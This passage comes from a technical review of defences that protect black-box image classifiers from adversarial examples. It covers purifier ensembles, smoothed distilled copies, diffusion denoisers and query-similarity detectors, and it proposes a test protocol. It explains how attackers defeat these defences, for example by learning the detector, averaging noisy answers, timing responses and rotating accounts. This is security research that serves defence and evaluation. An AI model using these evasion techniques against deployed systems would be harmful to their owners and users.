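| NAttack | 16.84 → 74.60 | 11.35 → 55.72 | 15.57 → 58.25 |
| SPSA | 23.79 → 85.04 | 19.18 → 59.67 | 21.27 → 61.06 |
| Boundary | 17.47 → 78.92 | 15.11 → 58.09 | 18.71 → 56.73 |
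| ZOO | 25.40 → 80.39 | 18.58 → 63.90 | 23.89 → 64.33 |

On CIFAR-10, the defence raises accuracy from 15.57–24.58 per cent to 56.73–66.19 per cent, depending on the attack. It restores 50 to 59 per cent of the accuracy lost on that dataset, and 73 to 84 per cent on traffic signs. Theagarajan and Bhanu describe the improvement as at least 3.5-fold, but they compare the lowest accuracy without the defence with the lowest accuracy with it, and on CIFAR-10 those come from different attacks. The smallest improvement for any single attack is 2.7-fold.

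These results are useful to an owner who expects attackers to reuse old images, such as ones made before the defence went into service. They also suggest that images built on the original are harder to purify than images built on a copy. On GTSRB, all six attacks left the defended system less accurate than the 86.18 per cent it scored under the worst of the three transfer attacks at the same perturbation. This makes sense because a query-based attack follows the original's decision boundary, and because the defender had tuned the thresholds and the number of rounds on the three transfer attacks.

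The limit of 1,000 queries is hard to believe for ZOO, which estimates the slope for one pixel value at a time. At two queries per value, 1,000 queries cover only 500 of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image. *Model Mimic Attack* (Lukyanov, Perminov and colleagues, 2024) reports an average of 300,000 queries or more for ZOO on a CIFAR-10 classifier, though with half the perturbation. Perhaps the limit applied to each step and not to the whole attack.

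The attacks also had more information than the deployed system would give. SimBA needs scores, so Theagarajan and Bhanu supplied the original classifier's logits instead of its hard labels. The replayed images were therefore stronger than a real attacker could easily produce, which counts in the defence's favour. But the attacker never saw how the defended system responded, so these results don't replace a live test.

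### How long the defence takes to break

In a separate experiment, Theagarajan and Bhanu gave the attacker knowledge of different parts of the defence and measured how long transfer attacks took to produce 50 successful adversarial images. They used CIFAR-10, a perturbation of 0.1 and two TITAN X graphics cards.

| What the attacker knows | Time for 50 IFGSM successes | Time for 50 PGD successes |
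|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the defence | 38 hours | 34 hours |
| PixelDefend | 28 hours | 25 hours |
| MagNet | 19 hours | 17 hours |
| ShieldNets | 14 hours | 14 hours |
| MagNet and PixelDefend | 9.55 hours | 6.30 hours |
| PixelDefend and ShieldNets | 8.70 hours | 8.25 hours |
| MagNet and ShieldNets | 6.65 hours | 5.40 hours |
| The detector | 17 minutes | 10 minutes |
| The detector, but the system purifies every image at least once | 34 hours | 31 hours |
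| The detector and all three purifiers | 7.5 minutes | 6 minutes |

The detector is the weak point because it determines whether an image is purified. An attacker who knows the detector searches for a small perturbation that changes the predicted class while keeping both uncertainties below their thresholds, so the purifiers never alter the image.

Purifying every image at least once closes this gap. To get past the detector, the attacker has to keep the perturbation weak, and Theagarajan and Bhanu found that one round of purification then removes it. But purifying every image also alters the harmless ones, which the detector was meant to prevent. They also tested this remedy only against an attacker who didn't know the purifiers. The table has no result for compulsory purification against an attacker who knows everything, so it is unclear whether the remedy strengthens the defence or just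 makes it depend on keeping the purifiers secret instead of the detector.

Theagarajan and Bhanu attribute the long times partly to randomness in PixelDefend and ShieldNets. They argue that an attack on a random system needs a number of steps proportional to $1/\lambda$ to reach an error of $\lambda$, exponentially more than an attack on a fixed one. For $\lambda=0.001$, that would be about 1,000 steps instead of about seven. Such convergence rates apply to well-behaved problems with a single minimum, but an attacker can stop before reaching a minimum, as soon as the classifier gives any wrong answer.

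### Why hours are a poor measure

Computing time depends on the hardware, the code and the number of cards. Thirty-eight hours on two cards is 76 card-hours, so an attacker with 76 such cards could finish in about an hour. If renting a card costs $1 an hour, each of the 50 images would cost about $1.50. That price might deter a prankster, but not someone who wants to get through a face-recognition gate.

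The times are also hard to reconcile with the accuracy results. Under IFGSM at half this perturbation, the defended CIFAR-10 system reached 77.86 per cent accuracy against an attacker who knew nothing about it. It got about 22 per cent of attacked images wrong, while the undefended original got about 5 per cent of clean ones wrong, a difference of about 17 points. At that rate, about 300 attempts should yield 50 successes, and computing 300 gradient-sign images for a CIFAR-10 network takes seconds. Even if many of the apparent mistakes were rejections, about a thousand attempts should be enough. The 38 hours may include training the attacker's copy, or may be the time needed to break 50 particular images. Either way, they don't show that an attacker with no knowledge of the system needs 38 hours to cause 50 mistakes.

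Comparisons with earlier defences have the same problem. Theagarajan and Bhanu mention that breaking ShieldNets alone took 27 hours for 50 IFGSM images on two cards of the same model. Yet an attacker who knew everything broke their whole ensemble, which contains ShieldNets, in 7.5 minutes. The difference must come from the attacker's knowledge or the attack's setup, since adding a detector and two purifiers can hardly have made the system 200 times weaker. A success rate at a stated perturbation and number of queries would be far more informative than a time.

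### Depending on secrecy

Theagarajan and Bhanu acknowledge that an attacker with full knowledge breaks their assumption of security through obscurity. Secrecy has some value, because an attacker who has to find a threshold by experiment makes more queries and more mistakes than one who can look it up. But the defence should still offer reasonable protection after the secret gets out, and by their own measurements it doesn't.

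The defence also keeps less secret than it appears to. All four purifier designs are public, and so is the method for training the detector, which needs only images and the original classifier's hard labels. An attacker who knew the design but not the weights could build their own detector and purifiers, choose thresholds in the same way and attack the combination. The table doesn't include this case, though it is probably the most realistic one for a published defence. The result would depend on how well attacks carry over from one trained detector to another, which Theagarajan and Bhanu didn't measure.

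DUCD is less exposed in principle because a correctly computed certificate holds even if the attacker knows every weight.

### What a querying attacker learns

An attacker who can query the system doesn't need to understand the purifier. If the system returns scores, the attacker can use finite differences to estimate the gradient of the purifier and original classifier combined, which is the gradient the attack needs. If the purifier removes small changes, many of the differences will be close to zero, and the attacker has to take larger steps. If the system returns only labels, a decision-based attack can follow the decision boundary of the combined system. Purification moves this boundary and may make it harder to follow, but the attacker can still find it with queries.

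The attacker never sees the detector's output, but can infer that the detector flagged an image when the system returns no class. A decision-based attacker can start from an image that the system accepts, then undo any step that leads to a rejection or to the correct class. The detector makes this search harder because it leaves fewer usable images, but each rejection also helps the attacker find the limits of what the system accepts.

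An attacker could learn even more by timing the answers. The system should answer sooner for an image that passes the detector at once than for one that goes through three rounds of purification, so the response time may reveal how suspicious each image looked, even when the system accepts them all. The defender can prevent this by delaying every answer to match the slowest case, but then all users have to wait that long.

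Randomness obstructs the attacker in a different way, because the same image can get different scores each time. Averaging repeated answers helps, but slowly. If each answer has an independent error with standard deviation $s$, the variances add up, so the sum of $n$ answers has variance $ns^2$ and standard deviation $s\sqrt n$. Dividing by $n$ gives the error of the average:

$$\frac{s\sqrt n}{n}=\frac{s}{\sqrt n}.$$

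Halving the error takes four times as many queries, and cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many.

In the earlier stop sign example, the probability fell from 0.800 to 0.797 when the attacker changed one pixel value by 0.01. If the system's randomness gives each score a standard deviation of 0.03, the difference between two single answers has an error of about 0.042, or 14 times the change the attacker wants to measure. To reduce this error to half the size of the change, the attacker must average 800 answers for each of the two images. A full gradient of a CIFAR-10 image would then take about 2.5 million queries instead of 3,073.

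Attackers can reduce the number of queries they need by taking larger steps. If the scores change at a roughly constant rate, a step ten times larger changes them about ten times as much, which cuts the number of answers needed from 800 to eight. Attackers can also save queries by shifting all the pixel values at once or by starting from a transferred image.

In *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2021), the researchers analyse an attacker who averages $M$ measurements against a system that adds noise to every incoming image:

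$$\tilde g=\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^{M}\frac{\ell(x+\mu u+\nu v_{j1})-\ell(x+\nu v_{j2})}{\mu}\,u.$$

Here $\mu$ is the attacker's step, $u$ is its direction, $\nu$ is the size of the system's noise, and $v_{j1}$ and $v_{j2}$ are fresh random draws. Their upper bound on the attack's error falls as $M$ grows, but a term proportional to $\nu^4d^3/\mu^2$ remains, where $d$ is the number of pixel values. They conclude that averaging has limited benefits, especially when the noise is large compared with the step. An upper bound can't quite prove this, because the actual error may be much lower. However, they report that their experiments agree.

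Results for other random defences differ on whether attackers can weaken them by averaging repeated answers. *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2023) reports that averaging five or ten answers weakened the random defences even when the total number of queries stayed the same, which left the attacker with a fifth or a tenth as many steps. *Mitigating Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Output Noise Perturbation* (2021), which studies noise added to the scores, reports that each gradient estimate took so many repeated queries that averaging was impractical. The difference probably depends on the kind and amount of noise, so each random defence needs its own test.

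Randomness can help even an attacker who sees only hard labels. If a system returns "stop sign" for 62 of 100 identical queries, the attacker can estimate that it returns that label with probability 0.62, give or take about 0.05. A system without randomness would return the same label every time, so repeating the query would not show how close the image is to the boundary. DUCD avoids most of this leakage because it takes a vote over thousands of noisy versions of the image before it answers, so its labels vary only when the vote is close.

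### DUCD under attack

Li and colleagues tested DUCD on CIFAR-10 with four attacks. AutoPGD and ACG both need gradients. AutoPGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, and ACG uses a different rule to choose its direction. HopSkipJump uses hard labels to estimate the direction of the decision boundary, and Square Attack changes random square patches and keeps the changes that help the attack.

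DUCD worked well against gradient attacks in $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$. As the perturbation grew, the attacks' success rate rose to 90 per cent, presumably against the undefended original, but DUCD kept it below 20 per cent. DUCD nearly failed under $\ell_\infty$ attacks, lowering a success rate close to 100 per cent by only about ten points. Smoothing the original did no better. The results for HopSkipJump and Square Attack were similar. DUCD performed about as well as the smoothed original, and all the defences did badly in $\ell_\infty$.

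Images are hard to certify against $\ell_\infty$ attacks because these attacks can change every pixel value, which makes them large in $\ell_2$. Li and colleagues suggest instead that the attacks are highly localised. A change of 8/255 to every value of a CIFAR-10 image has an $\ell_2$ size of 1.74, and at that radius Cohen and colleagues' certified accuracy was between 7 and 13 per cent. Gaussian smoothing therefore offers hardly any guarantee against such an attack.

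The attack results also contradict the certified accuracies in the same paper. Its table states that DUCD is certifiably right on 49.20 per cent of images at an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 1. No perturbation can exceed that radius, so if the figure were correct, no attack could succeed on more than 50.8 per cent of images. A success rate of about 90 per cent is strong evidence, independent of the argument about grey images, that the $\ell_\infty$ certificates are wrong.

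Li and colleagues do not state which system answered the queries from HopSkipJump and Square Attack. They call the tests adaptive, which would mean attacking the smoothed copy and averaging gradients over its noise, but they never state that they did this.

The only hint about which network was attacked comes from the copy made with CIFAR-10.1. It kept the success rate of $\ell_\infty$ attacks below 50 per cent, far better than copies made from the original's own training images. Li and colleagues suggest that the difference between the two datasets made the attack less effective. This explanation makes sense if they computed the attacks on the original, or on another network trained on CIFAR-10, and then sent the images to DUCD, because fewer attacks should carry over to a copy that is less like the attacked network. If they had attacked each smoothed copy directly, there would be no obvious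 reason for the least accurate copy to resist so much better.

The gradient attacks were therefore probably transfer attacks, and the query-based ones may have been replays. The $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ results can't be treated as results of a live test. The $\ell_\infty$ failure is more informative, because an attacker who queried DUCD directly could still use the images that caused the failure and would have other options.

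### Attackers who distil

An attacker can also combine queries with distillation, training a copy that needs to be accurate only around one target image. Lukyanov and colleagues do this for systems that return scores. Their attacker

1. queries a few ordinary images and the target image, and trains a small copy on the scores;
2. uses PGD to find images near the target that fool the copy;
3. sends these to the real system and stops if one of them succeeds;
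4. otherwise adds the failed images and their scores to the training set, retrains the copy and tries again.

Each failed attempt improves the copy in the region that matters. On an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier with 82 per cent accuracy, the attack needed an average of 32.8 queries to find its first adversarial image, compared with 368 for Square Attack and 3,578 for NES. These averages leave out failed attacks, and NES was allowed a larger perturbation. The copy was a very small network that began with ten images. When the attacker used a ResNet-18 instead, the average rose to 530, because a larger network needs more data to imitate the target. *Knowledge distillation in local-region for black-box adversarial examples* (Lukyanov, Perminov and colleagues, 2025) again reported far fewer queries and a high success rate from retraining on failed attempts.

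The 2024 paper also proves that the attack succeeds after a finite number of rounds. The failed images all lie within a limited distance of the target, so if the attacker keeps finding new ones, two must eventually be very close together. The copy has already learned the system's scores for the older image. If the difference between the copy's scores and the system's changes at a limited rate, the copy and the system must nearly agree on the newer image too, so if it fools the copy, it also fools the system. The proof does not show how many rounds are needed, and it applies only to systems that return scores.

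Chistyakova and Pautov (2026), in *Contract And Conquer*, extend the idea to hard labels and do give a number. Their attacker starts with the 299 images closest to the target from a pool of 10,000, and shrinks the search area after each failure. Let $\delta$ be the starting radius, $\tau<1$ the factor by which it shrinks, $\gamma$ the fastest rate at which the copy's probabilities can change, and $\varepsilon$ half the minimum lead of the copy's top class on its training images. The attack succeeds by the time the number of rounds $n$ satisfies

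$$\tau^{\,n-1}\delta\le\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma}.$$

With the paper's $\delta=0.125$ and $\tau=0.99$, and assumed values of $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\gamma=20$, this takes about 320 rounds. The ImageNet tests allowed 500 queries per image. The starting set uses about 300, which leaves enough for roughly 20 rounds of ten attempts each. The guaranteed shrinkage over 20 rounds is less than a fifth, so the good results probably come more from the local copy than from the guarantee.

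Those results are still strong. The attack succeeded on all 100 test images, with an average of 488 queries against a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and 291 against one trained on CIFAR-10. At the price assumed earlier, 488 queries cost about 49 cents. A decision-based attack such as HopSkipJump starts from an image that the classifier already gets wrong, so the success rate matters less than the distance to the clean image. On CIFAR-10, the average largest change to a pixel value was 0.061, or 16 brightness levels, compared with 0.071 for GeoDA, the closest competing attack. On ImageNet it was 0.153, or 39 levels, far more than the eight levels common in tests of defences.

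Both guarantees assume that the attacker can fool the local copy in every round, so neither contradicts a valid smoothing certificate. If a defended system returns the right class for every image within the permitted distance, each failed attempt adds a correctly labelled point to the copy's training set. A copy whose scores change at a limited rate must eventually classify every image within that distance correctly. The attacker can then no longer fool it, and the guarantees no longer apply.

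The guarantees in *Contract And Conquer* also require the system to return the same label each time it receives the same image, because the proof treats stored labels as permanent. A random purifier may return different labels. The attacker could use the most frequent of several answers, though this would take more queries, or treat rejection as an extra class for the local copy to learn. Neither team tried the attack on a defended system. Nothing in the method prevents it from imitating a purifier and the original classifier together, so any live test of these defences should include it.

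### If the defender's copy leaks

A leaked copy gives an attacker the gradients that the black box was supposed to hide. The attacker also doesn't have to send the queries needed to make a copy, up to 20 million for DUCD, so none of them appear in the owner's log.

The leak would also help an attacker who distils locally. The attacker could start with the leaked copy and correct it near the target image, instead of training a new network from a few hundred answers. Nobody seems to have measured how much this would help, but it should help most when the leaked copy agrees closely with the original. The defender therefore faces a trade-off, because the same features make a copy useful for both training a purifier and attacking the original.

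Stealing the defender's copy alone might not help an attacker much, because in Theagarajan and Bhanu's main transfer tests the attacker's copy already had the same architecture and training data. Stealing the detector as well would help far more, because knowing about it cut the attack time from 38 hours to 17 minutes. An attacker with the copy, the detector and the purifiers could build a close imitation of the whole system and attack it in private.

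DBMA and the purification loop don't need the copy to answer users, so the defender can reduce this risk by keeping it offline or deleting it. After deleting it, the defender can't run the agreement checks that use it and would have to make a new copy before retraining the defence. DUCD's copy has to stay on the machines that answer users. If that copy leaks, a valid certificate still holds, but attackers can search for weaknesses outside the certified radius for as long as they like. Retraining the original wouldn't solve the problem, because many attacks on the old copy would probably still work on a new network trained on the same images.

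### A test that would settle the question

A decisive test would attack the complete system in the form that users meet it, including the detector, the random steps, the rejections and the hard labels. It could run as follows:

1. Choose 1,000 images that the system accepts and classifies correctly when nobody has attacked them. Report separately how many clean images it rejects or misclassifies.
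2. Fix the permitted perturbation in advance, at 8/255 in $\ell_\infty$ and at a stated radius in $\ell_2$.
3. Attack the system live with HopSkipJump and *Contract And Conquer*. If it returns scores, add Square Attack and *Model Mimic Attack*.
4. Tell the attackers how the defence works. Let them average repeated answers, treat rejections as failures and begin with images computed on their own imitation of the defence.
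5. Record the success rate after 100, 1,000 and 10,000 queries per image. If the system is random, send each successful image again 20 times and report how often it still works.
6. Repeat the same attacks on the undefended original, and on a version of the defence trained without the copy.
7. Give a final attacker the copy and every weight in the defence, to find out what remains after a leak.

The control without the copy matters because any purifier that blurs or randomises images may slow a querying attacker. Only a difference between the two versions would show that distillation contributed to the protection.

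With 1,000 images, the sampling error is at most about three percentage points either way. Running one attack at 10,000 queries per image takes up to 10 million queries, which would cost $10,000 and take nearly 12 days through a paid interface at the assumed price and speed. A research team that trains its own original classifier can run the test locally and pay only for the computing.

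## Defences that do without a distilled copy

Nobody seems to have run the control proposed above, building the same defence with and without a distilled copy. The nearest substitute is to compare defences that use a copy with defences that don't. The most developed defences without a copy put a denoiser in front of the original classifier and smooth the combination. Others try to disrupt the attacker's search.

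### Removing noise that the defender added

DUCD smooths a copy because ordinary classifiers fail on very noisy images and an outsider can't retrain the original. Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Denoised Smoothing*, solved the same problem with the original still in place. The defender adds Gaussian noise $\varepsilon$ to the image, removes most of it with a denoiser $D$, and sends the result to the original $f$. After many repetitions with fresh noise, the system returns the most frequent class:

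$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\;\mathbb P\big(f(D(x+\varepsilon))=c\big).$$

The denoiser and the original together take the place of the copy in the smoothing formula, and Cohen and colleagues' certified radius applies unchanged.

Purification is harder than what this denoiser does. The denoiser only has to remove noise that the defender added, which always has the same distribution, whereas a purifier must undo a perturbation that an attacker may have designed to survive purification.

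The defender can train the denoiser on either term of the denoising loss given earlier. The squared-error term needs images but no labels or queries. Salman and colleagues got better results with the other term, the stability loss, which needs a classifier's gradients. For a black-box original, they took the gradients from stand-ins, which were ordinary networks trained on the same task with labelled images. Because the stand-ins were trained without the original's answers, they aren't distilled copies, and training the denoiser requires no queries to the original.

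The table gives certified accuracies in per cent. The last column shows what an owner could achieve by retraining the classifier on noisy images.

| Original and $\ell_2$ radius | No denoiser | Denoiser trained on stand-ins | Denoiser trained on the original's gradients | Retrained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet, 0.25 | 32 | 48 | 50 | 62 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet, 0.50 | 4 | 31 | 33 | 52 |
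| ResNet-50, ImageNet, 1.00 | 0 | 12 | 14 | 39 |
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-10, 0.25 | 7 | 45 | 56 | 59 |
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-10, 0.50 | 3 | 20 | 41 | 45 |
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-10, 1.00 | 0 | 13 | 19 | 21 |

Replacing the stand-ins with a distilled copy would probably gain at most the difference between the two denoiser columns, because a copy's gradients are unlikely to be more useful than the original's. That difference is two points on ImageNet, but 11 and 21 points at the smaller radii on CIFAR-10.

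The ImageNet difference may be misleadingly small. The stand-ins for the ResNet-50 were a ResNet-18 and a ResNet-34 trained on the same photographs, which is about as close as a stand-in can get without distillation. Salman and colleagues also lacked the computing power to train an ImageNet denoiser on the stability loss from the start, so they only fine-tuned one already trained on squared error. On CIFAR-10, training on the stability loss from the start gave the best results, but the denoiser needed 14 stand-ins to work well on an unfamiliar classifier, while fine-tuning needed only one. A defender of an unusual medical classifier might not find even one stand-in, and a distilled copy would then be much more useful.

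A poor stand-in also does less harm here than a poor copy in DBMA, because the defender computes each certificate from the original classifier's predictions on the denoised images. If the denoiser works better with the stand-in than with the original, the vote is more divided, so the radius shrinks or the system abstains, but the guarantee still holds.

The drawback is that this defence needs many queries in daily use. Salman and colleagues certified each image with 10,000 noisy versions, which would cost $10 and take 17 minutes per image at the price and speed assumed earlier. They also tested commercial services from Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Clarifai, but could afford only 100 images with 100 noisy versions each. The denoisers improved certified accuracy on all four services. Those trained on the stability loss generally did best, even though their stand-ins were public ResNets unrelated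 to the services. However, with 100 samples, a noise level of 0.25 and the usual error probability, no certified radius can exceed 0.375, even if all the answers agree.

### Ready-made diffusion denoisers

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, dispensed with training the denoiser too. They used a public diffusion network, which has learned to remove noise at many levels. At each level, the network expects a clean image multiplied by $\sqrt\alpha$, plus noise of variance $1-\alpha$. The defender has an unscaled image with noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and therefore chooses the level at which

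$$\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}=\sigma^2,$$

multiplies the noisy image by $\sqrt\alpha$ and runs the network once. If $\sigma$ is 0.5 on the network's own pixel scale, $\alpha$ is 0.8 and the image must be multiplied by 0.894.

A diffusion network normally runs hundreds of times to generate a picture. Carlini and colleagues found that a single run gave blurry but mostly faithful images, while the full process added sharp, false details that could make a picture look like another class. A more advanced procedure, which runs the network 35 times without random steps, did better. At a noise level of 1.0, it raised a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy on denoised images from 35.8 to 53.8 per cent. This procedure should suit an outside defender who pays for each query, since it needs more local computing but no more queries.

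On ImageNet, Carlini and colleagues' system certified 71.1 per cent of images at a radius of 0.5, against 31 per cent for Salman and colleagues' denoiser trained on stand-ins. Much of this gain comes from a better classifier, which has 88.6 per cent clean accuracy. The CIFAR-10 results are a fairer comparison. With a Wide-ResNet trained only on CIFAR-10, the system certified 55.7 per cent at a radius of 0.5, against 20 per cent for the denoiser trained on stand-ins and 41 per cent for the one trained on the original's gradients. The classifiers still differ, and Carlini and colleagues used ten times as many samples. Even so, a better denoiser seems to have helped more than access to the original's gradients, which weakens the case for training a copy to supply them.

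This defence needs a diffusion network for the right kind of image. The CIFAR-10 network was trained on CIFAR-10's own training images, which an outside defender may not have. The defence also reduces accuracy on clean images. The Wide-ResNet's clean accuracy fell from 95.2 per cent to 83.8 per cent at a noise level of 0.25 and to 65.8 per cent at 0.5.

The method is weakest under heavy noise. At a radius of 3.0 on ImageNet, it certified 13.1 per cent of images, against 23.4 per cent for the best classifier trained specially for smoothing. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, explain why. Write the added noise as $\sigma\epsilon$, and let $\hat\epsilon$ be the network's estimate of $\epsilon$. The denoised image is then

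$$\hat x=x+\sigma(\epsilon-\hat\epsilon),$$

so the larger the noise level, the more any error in the estimate distorts the image that the classifier receives. Their remedy is to search for noise that confuses the classifier most after denoising, and to train the classifier on the resulting images. They report the best certified accuracies so far on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

An outside defender could apply this remedy only to a copy. Carlini and colleagues tested a simpler form of it by fine-tuning the Wide-ResNet on denoised images. Its certified accuracy rose from 55.7 to 63.8 per cent at a radius of 0.5 and from 26.1 to 36.4 per cent at a radius of 1.0. A system like DUCD, which serves a copy, could put a diffusion denoiser in front of the copy and also fine-tune the copy. This combination appears to be untested.

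### Estimating the original's own gradients

To train a denoiser on the stability loss without a stand-in, Zhang and colleagues query the original classifier with small changes to the input along random directions and average the results to estimate the gradient. The error of this estimate grows with the number of pixel values $d$, as the case of a single direction shows.

Let $g$ be the true gradient and $u$ a random direction of length one. For a small step, the estimate is $d\,(g\cdot u)\,u$. In many dimensions, $u$ is nearly at right angles to $g$, and the average of $(g\cdot u)^2$ is only $\|g\|^2/d$. Multiplying by $d$ makes the estimate right on average, but it also stretches each one far along the arbitrary direction $u$. Averaging over $q$ independent directions gives a mean squared error of

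$$\frac{d-1}{q}\,\|g\|^2.$$

For a CIFAR-10 image, with $d=3{,}072$ and $q=192$, this is about $16\|g\|^2$, so the typical error is about four times as long as the gradient.

ZO-AE-DS, Zhang and colleagues' system, reduces $d$ with an autoencoder. The defender

1. trains an encoder to compress each image into 192 numbers and a decoder to rebuild the image from them;
2. freezes the decoder and treats it and the original as a single black box with 192 inputs;
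3. passes a noisy image through the denoiser and encoder, changes each of the 192 numbers in turn, and sends the decoded pictures to the original;
4. uses the estimated gradient to improve the denoiser and the encoder, whose weights the defender has.

Random directions would now give an error about as large as the gradient. But 192 queries are enough to measure the slope for each input separately, which leaves only the small error from the finite step. The table shows the CIFAR-10 results for a ResNet-110, with 192 directions wherever gradients are estimated.

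| Source of gradients | Clean (%) | Radius 0.25 (%) | Radius 0.50 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True gradients | 71.80 | 51.74 | 30.22 |
| True gradients, with autoencoder | 75.97 | 59.12 | 38.50 |
| Random directions | 44.81 | 19.16 | 5.06 |
| Random directions, with autoencoder | 63.13 | 45.69 | 27.84 |
| Every input in turn, with autoencoder | 72.23 | 54.87 | 35.50 |

Replacing true gradients with direct estimates lowers certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 from 30.22 to 5.06 per cent. The main gain, from 19.16 to 54.87 per cent at a radius of 64/255 (about 0.25), comes from two changes. The autoencoder alone raises accuracy to 45.69 per cent, and measuring every input adds another nine points. The autoencoder also helps when the gradients are exact, so better estimates don't explain all of its benefit. Zhang and colleagues suggest that it also smooths the image further.

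For the same architecture and dataset, Salman and colleagues' stand-ins gave 45 and 20 per cent at these two radii. ZO-AE-DS scores about 10 and 15 percentage points higher, which suggests that information from the original classifier is valuable.

The method would also cost $5.8 million and take 18 years at the assumed price and speed. Zhang and colleagues train for 600 passes through 50,000 images, at about 193 queries per image, or 5.8 billion queries in total. The 20 million queries in Li and colleagues' disputed comparison would be about 0.3 per cent of that total. The method also needs scores.

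Larger images make the compression harder. In a test on ten broad ImageNet classes, the autoencoder reduced 150,528 pixel values to 1,152 numbers. This lowered clean accuracy from 89.33 to 71.07 per cent even with true gradients, and to 63.60 per cent with estimated ones. An autoencoder that kept more detail would need more queries for every training image.

Verma, Subramanyam and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Zeroth-order Black-Box Defense with Robust UNet Denoiser*, replaced the denoiser with a U-Net, the type of network that DBMA uses. They also added two losses. One compares the original's outputs for each clean image and its denoised version, and the other compares the feature distributions of the clean and denoised images. They report gains in clean accuracy of 35 points without an autoencoder and 9 points with one. Accuracy at a radius of 0.5 improved by similar amounts, from 5.01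 to 38.31 per cent without the autoencoder and from 33.21 to 42.90 per cent with it.

With the autoencoder, most of that improvement seems to come from the new losses. The U-Net trained with cross-entropy alone reached 36.01 per cent, less than three points above the older system. The feature loss accounts for much of the rest, but an outsider may not be able to use it. Verma and colleagues don't say clearly whether "features" means the original model's outputs or its internal values, which a black box hides.

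Some results are also odd. At a radius of 0.75, the full system certified 30.23 per cent of images with 20 queries per estimate but only 23.21 per cent with 192. More queries should give better gradients, so the exact figures need an independent check. The new method doesn't reduce the number of training queries either. It again runs for 600 passes, and the version with the autoencoder measures each input on both sides, which doubles the queries to about 11.5 billion.

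### The argument against surrogates

Zhang and colleagues give two reasons for avoiding a surrogate. First, the defender must know the original model's type and purpose to choose one, and a defender without medical training may lack that knowledge when the model classifies medical scans. Second, they argue that extracting a copy instead takes a very large number of queries, even for a task as simple as MNIST.

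The objection about choosing a surrogate is stronger against ready-made stand-ins than against distilled copies, because a stand-in must already have learned the same task from someone else's labels, while a distilled copy gets its labels from the original. Theagarajan and Bhanu copied a face recogniser without knowing whose faces it recognised, and their copies had a different architecture from the originals. The defender still has to know roughly what kind of image to send, but so does a defender using ZO-AE-DS. In these tests, ZO-AE-DS learned from the CIFAR-10 training photographs.

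The objection about queries is less convincing now. A defender with suitable images can label a CIFAR-10 training set with 50,000 queries, and even the data-free methods described earlier used millions or tens of millions. ZO-AE-DS uses more than a hundred times the largest of these recent query counts.

The argument's remaining point is that a copy's gradients may differ from the original's, and neither paper measures how much this matters for distilled copies. A direct test would train three denoisers for the same original, one with ordinary stand-ins, one with a distilled copy and one with estimated gradients, and compare them at equal numbers of queries. With fewer than a billion queries, the denoiser trained with the copy would probably do best.

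### Watching for an attacker's queries

A query-based attack sends many nearly identical images, which ordinary users rarely do. In 2019, Chen, Carlini and Wagner proposed a detector based on this difference. It converts each query into a list of features and measures the query's average distance to its nearest neighbours among the same account's earlier queries. If that distance is too small, the system bans the account.

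*Blacklight*, a 2022 paper by Li, Shan and colleagues, shows how an attacker can get round this by changing accounts. The detector needed just over 50 queries to recognise an attack. In one example, it rejected only six of an attacker's 328 queries, and the attack succeeded. Comparing queries across all accounts would prevent this, but comparing a query with a million stored CIFAR-10 images took about 240 times as long as classifying it.

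Their system, Blacklight, needs little computation for this comparison. It rounds the pixel values so that tiny changes tend to disappear, then computes a fingerprint, a small set of one-way hashes of the image's contents. Nearly identical images share many hashes. If a new fingerprint overlaps too much with any stored one, Blacklight rejects the query, whichever account sent it.

Li, Shan and colleagues tested Blacklight against eight query-based attacks. It detected seven of them within two to nine queries and the Boundary attack within 50 on average. Rejecting the detected queries reduced the success rate of all eight attacks to zero, even when the attacker kept trying. The researchers also report that Blacklight withstood attackers who knew about it, including one with perfect gradient estimates.

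Later work contradicts that last result. In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure Against Black-box Attacks* (2023), Feng, Hooda and colleagues adapted existing attacks to adjust their queries based on a detector's rejections. Success rates against recent similarity detectors rose from almost zero to almost 100 per cent. Similarity detection therefore stops standard attacks but shouldn't be the only defence against a determined attacker.

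Blacklight also doesn't stop transfer attacks, because the photographs used to train an attacker's copy needn't resemble one another. The Blacklight paper recommends adversarial training against such attacks, but an outside defender can't use that method.

A similarity detector such as Blacklight would also cause trouble for some honest users. A fixed traffic camera, for example, sends almost the same picture all day. Denoised smoothing sends the original classifier hundreds of similar images for each answer, and ZO-AE-DS does so throughout training. The detector may well block an outside defender who uses either method, unless the classifier's owner exempts that account.

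### Adding noise to each query

*Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2021) analyses an even simpler defence, which adds fresh noise to each image before classifying it. The noise hides the small score differences that attackers measure.

Adding light noise to each input requires no training or extra queries, but it provides no robustness certificate, because that would take a vote over many noisy copies. It probably does little against an adversarial image already made on another model, because light noise leaves most of the perturbation in place.

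Heavier noise would obstruct attackers more, but it makes an ordinary classifier inaccurate. In Salman and colleagues' tests without a denoiser, noise heavy enough to certify a radius of 0.5 left the ImageNet ResNet-50 with 12 per cent clean accuracy. An outside defender could remove some of the noise with a denoiser before querying the original classifier. This is denoised smoothing with a single sample, and the defender could take more samples for the most important images.

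### Costs and conditions compared

Whether a copy is worth making depends largely on how many images the system has to classify. Even if smoothing the original took only 100 noisy versions per image, instead of the 4,000 assumed earlier, a copy made from 50,000 stored answers would reduce the total number of queries after 500 images, and one made with DUCD's 20 million queries would do so after 200,000. For a service with little traffic, a public diffusion denoiser in front of the original is simpler than a copy and provides the same kind of guarantee.

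In the table, accuracies are percentages on unattacked images, and an arrow separates the figures before and after the defence.

| Defence | What the defender needs | Queries to build it | Queries to the original per image in use | Guarantee | Clean accuracy | Can an outsider deploy it? |
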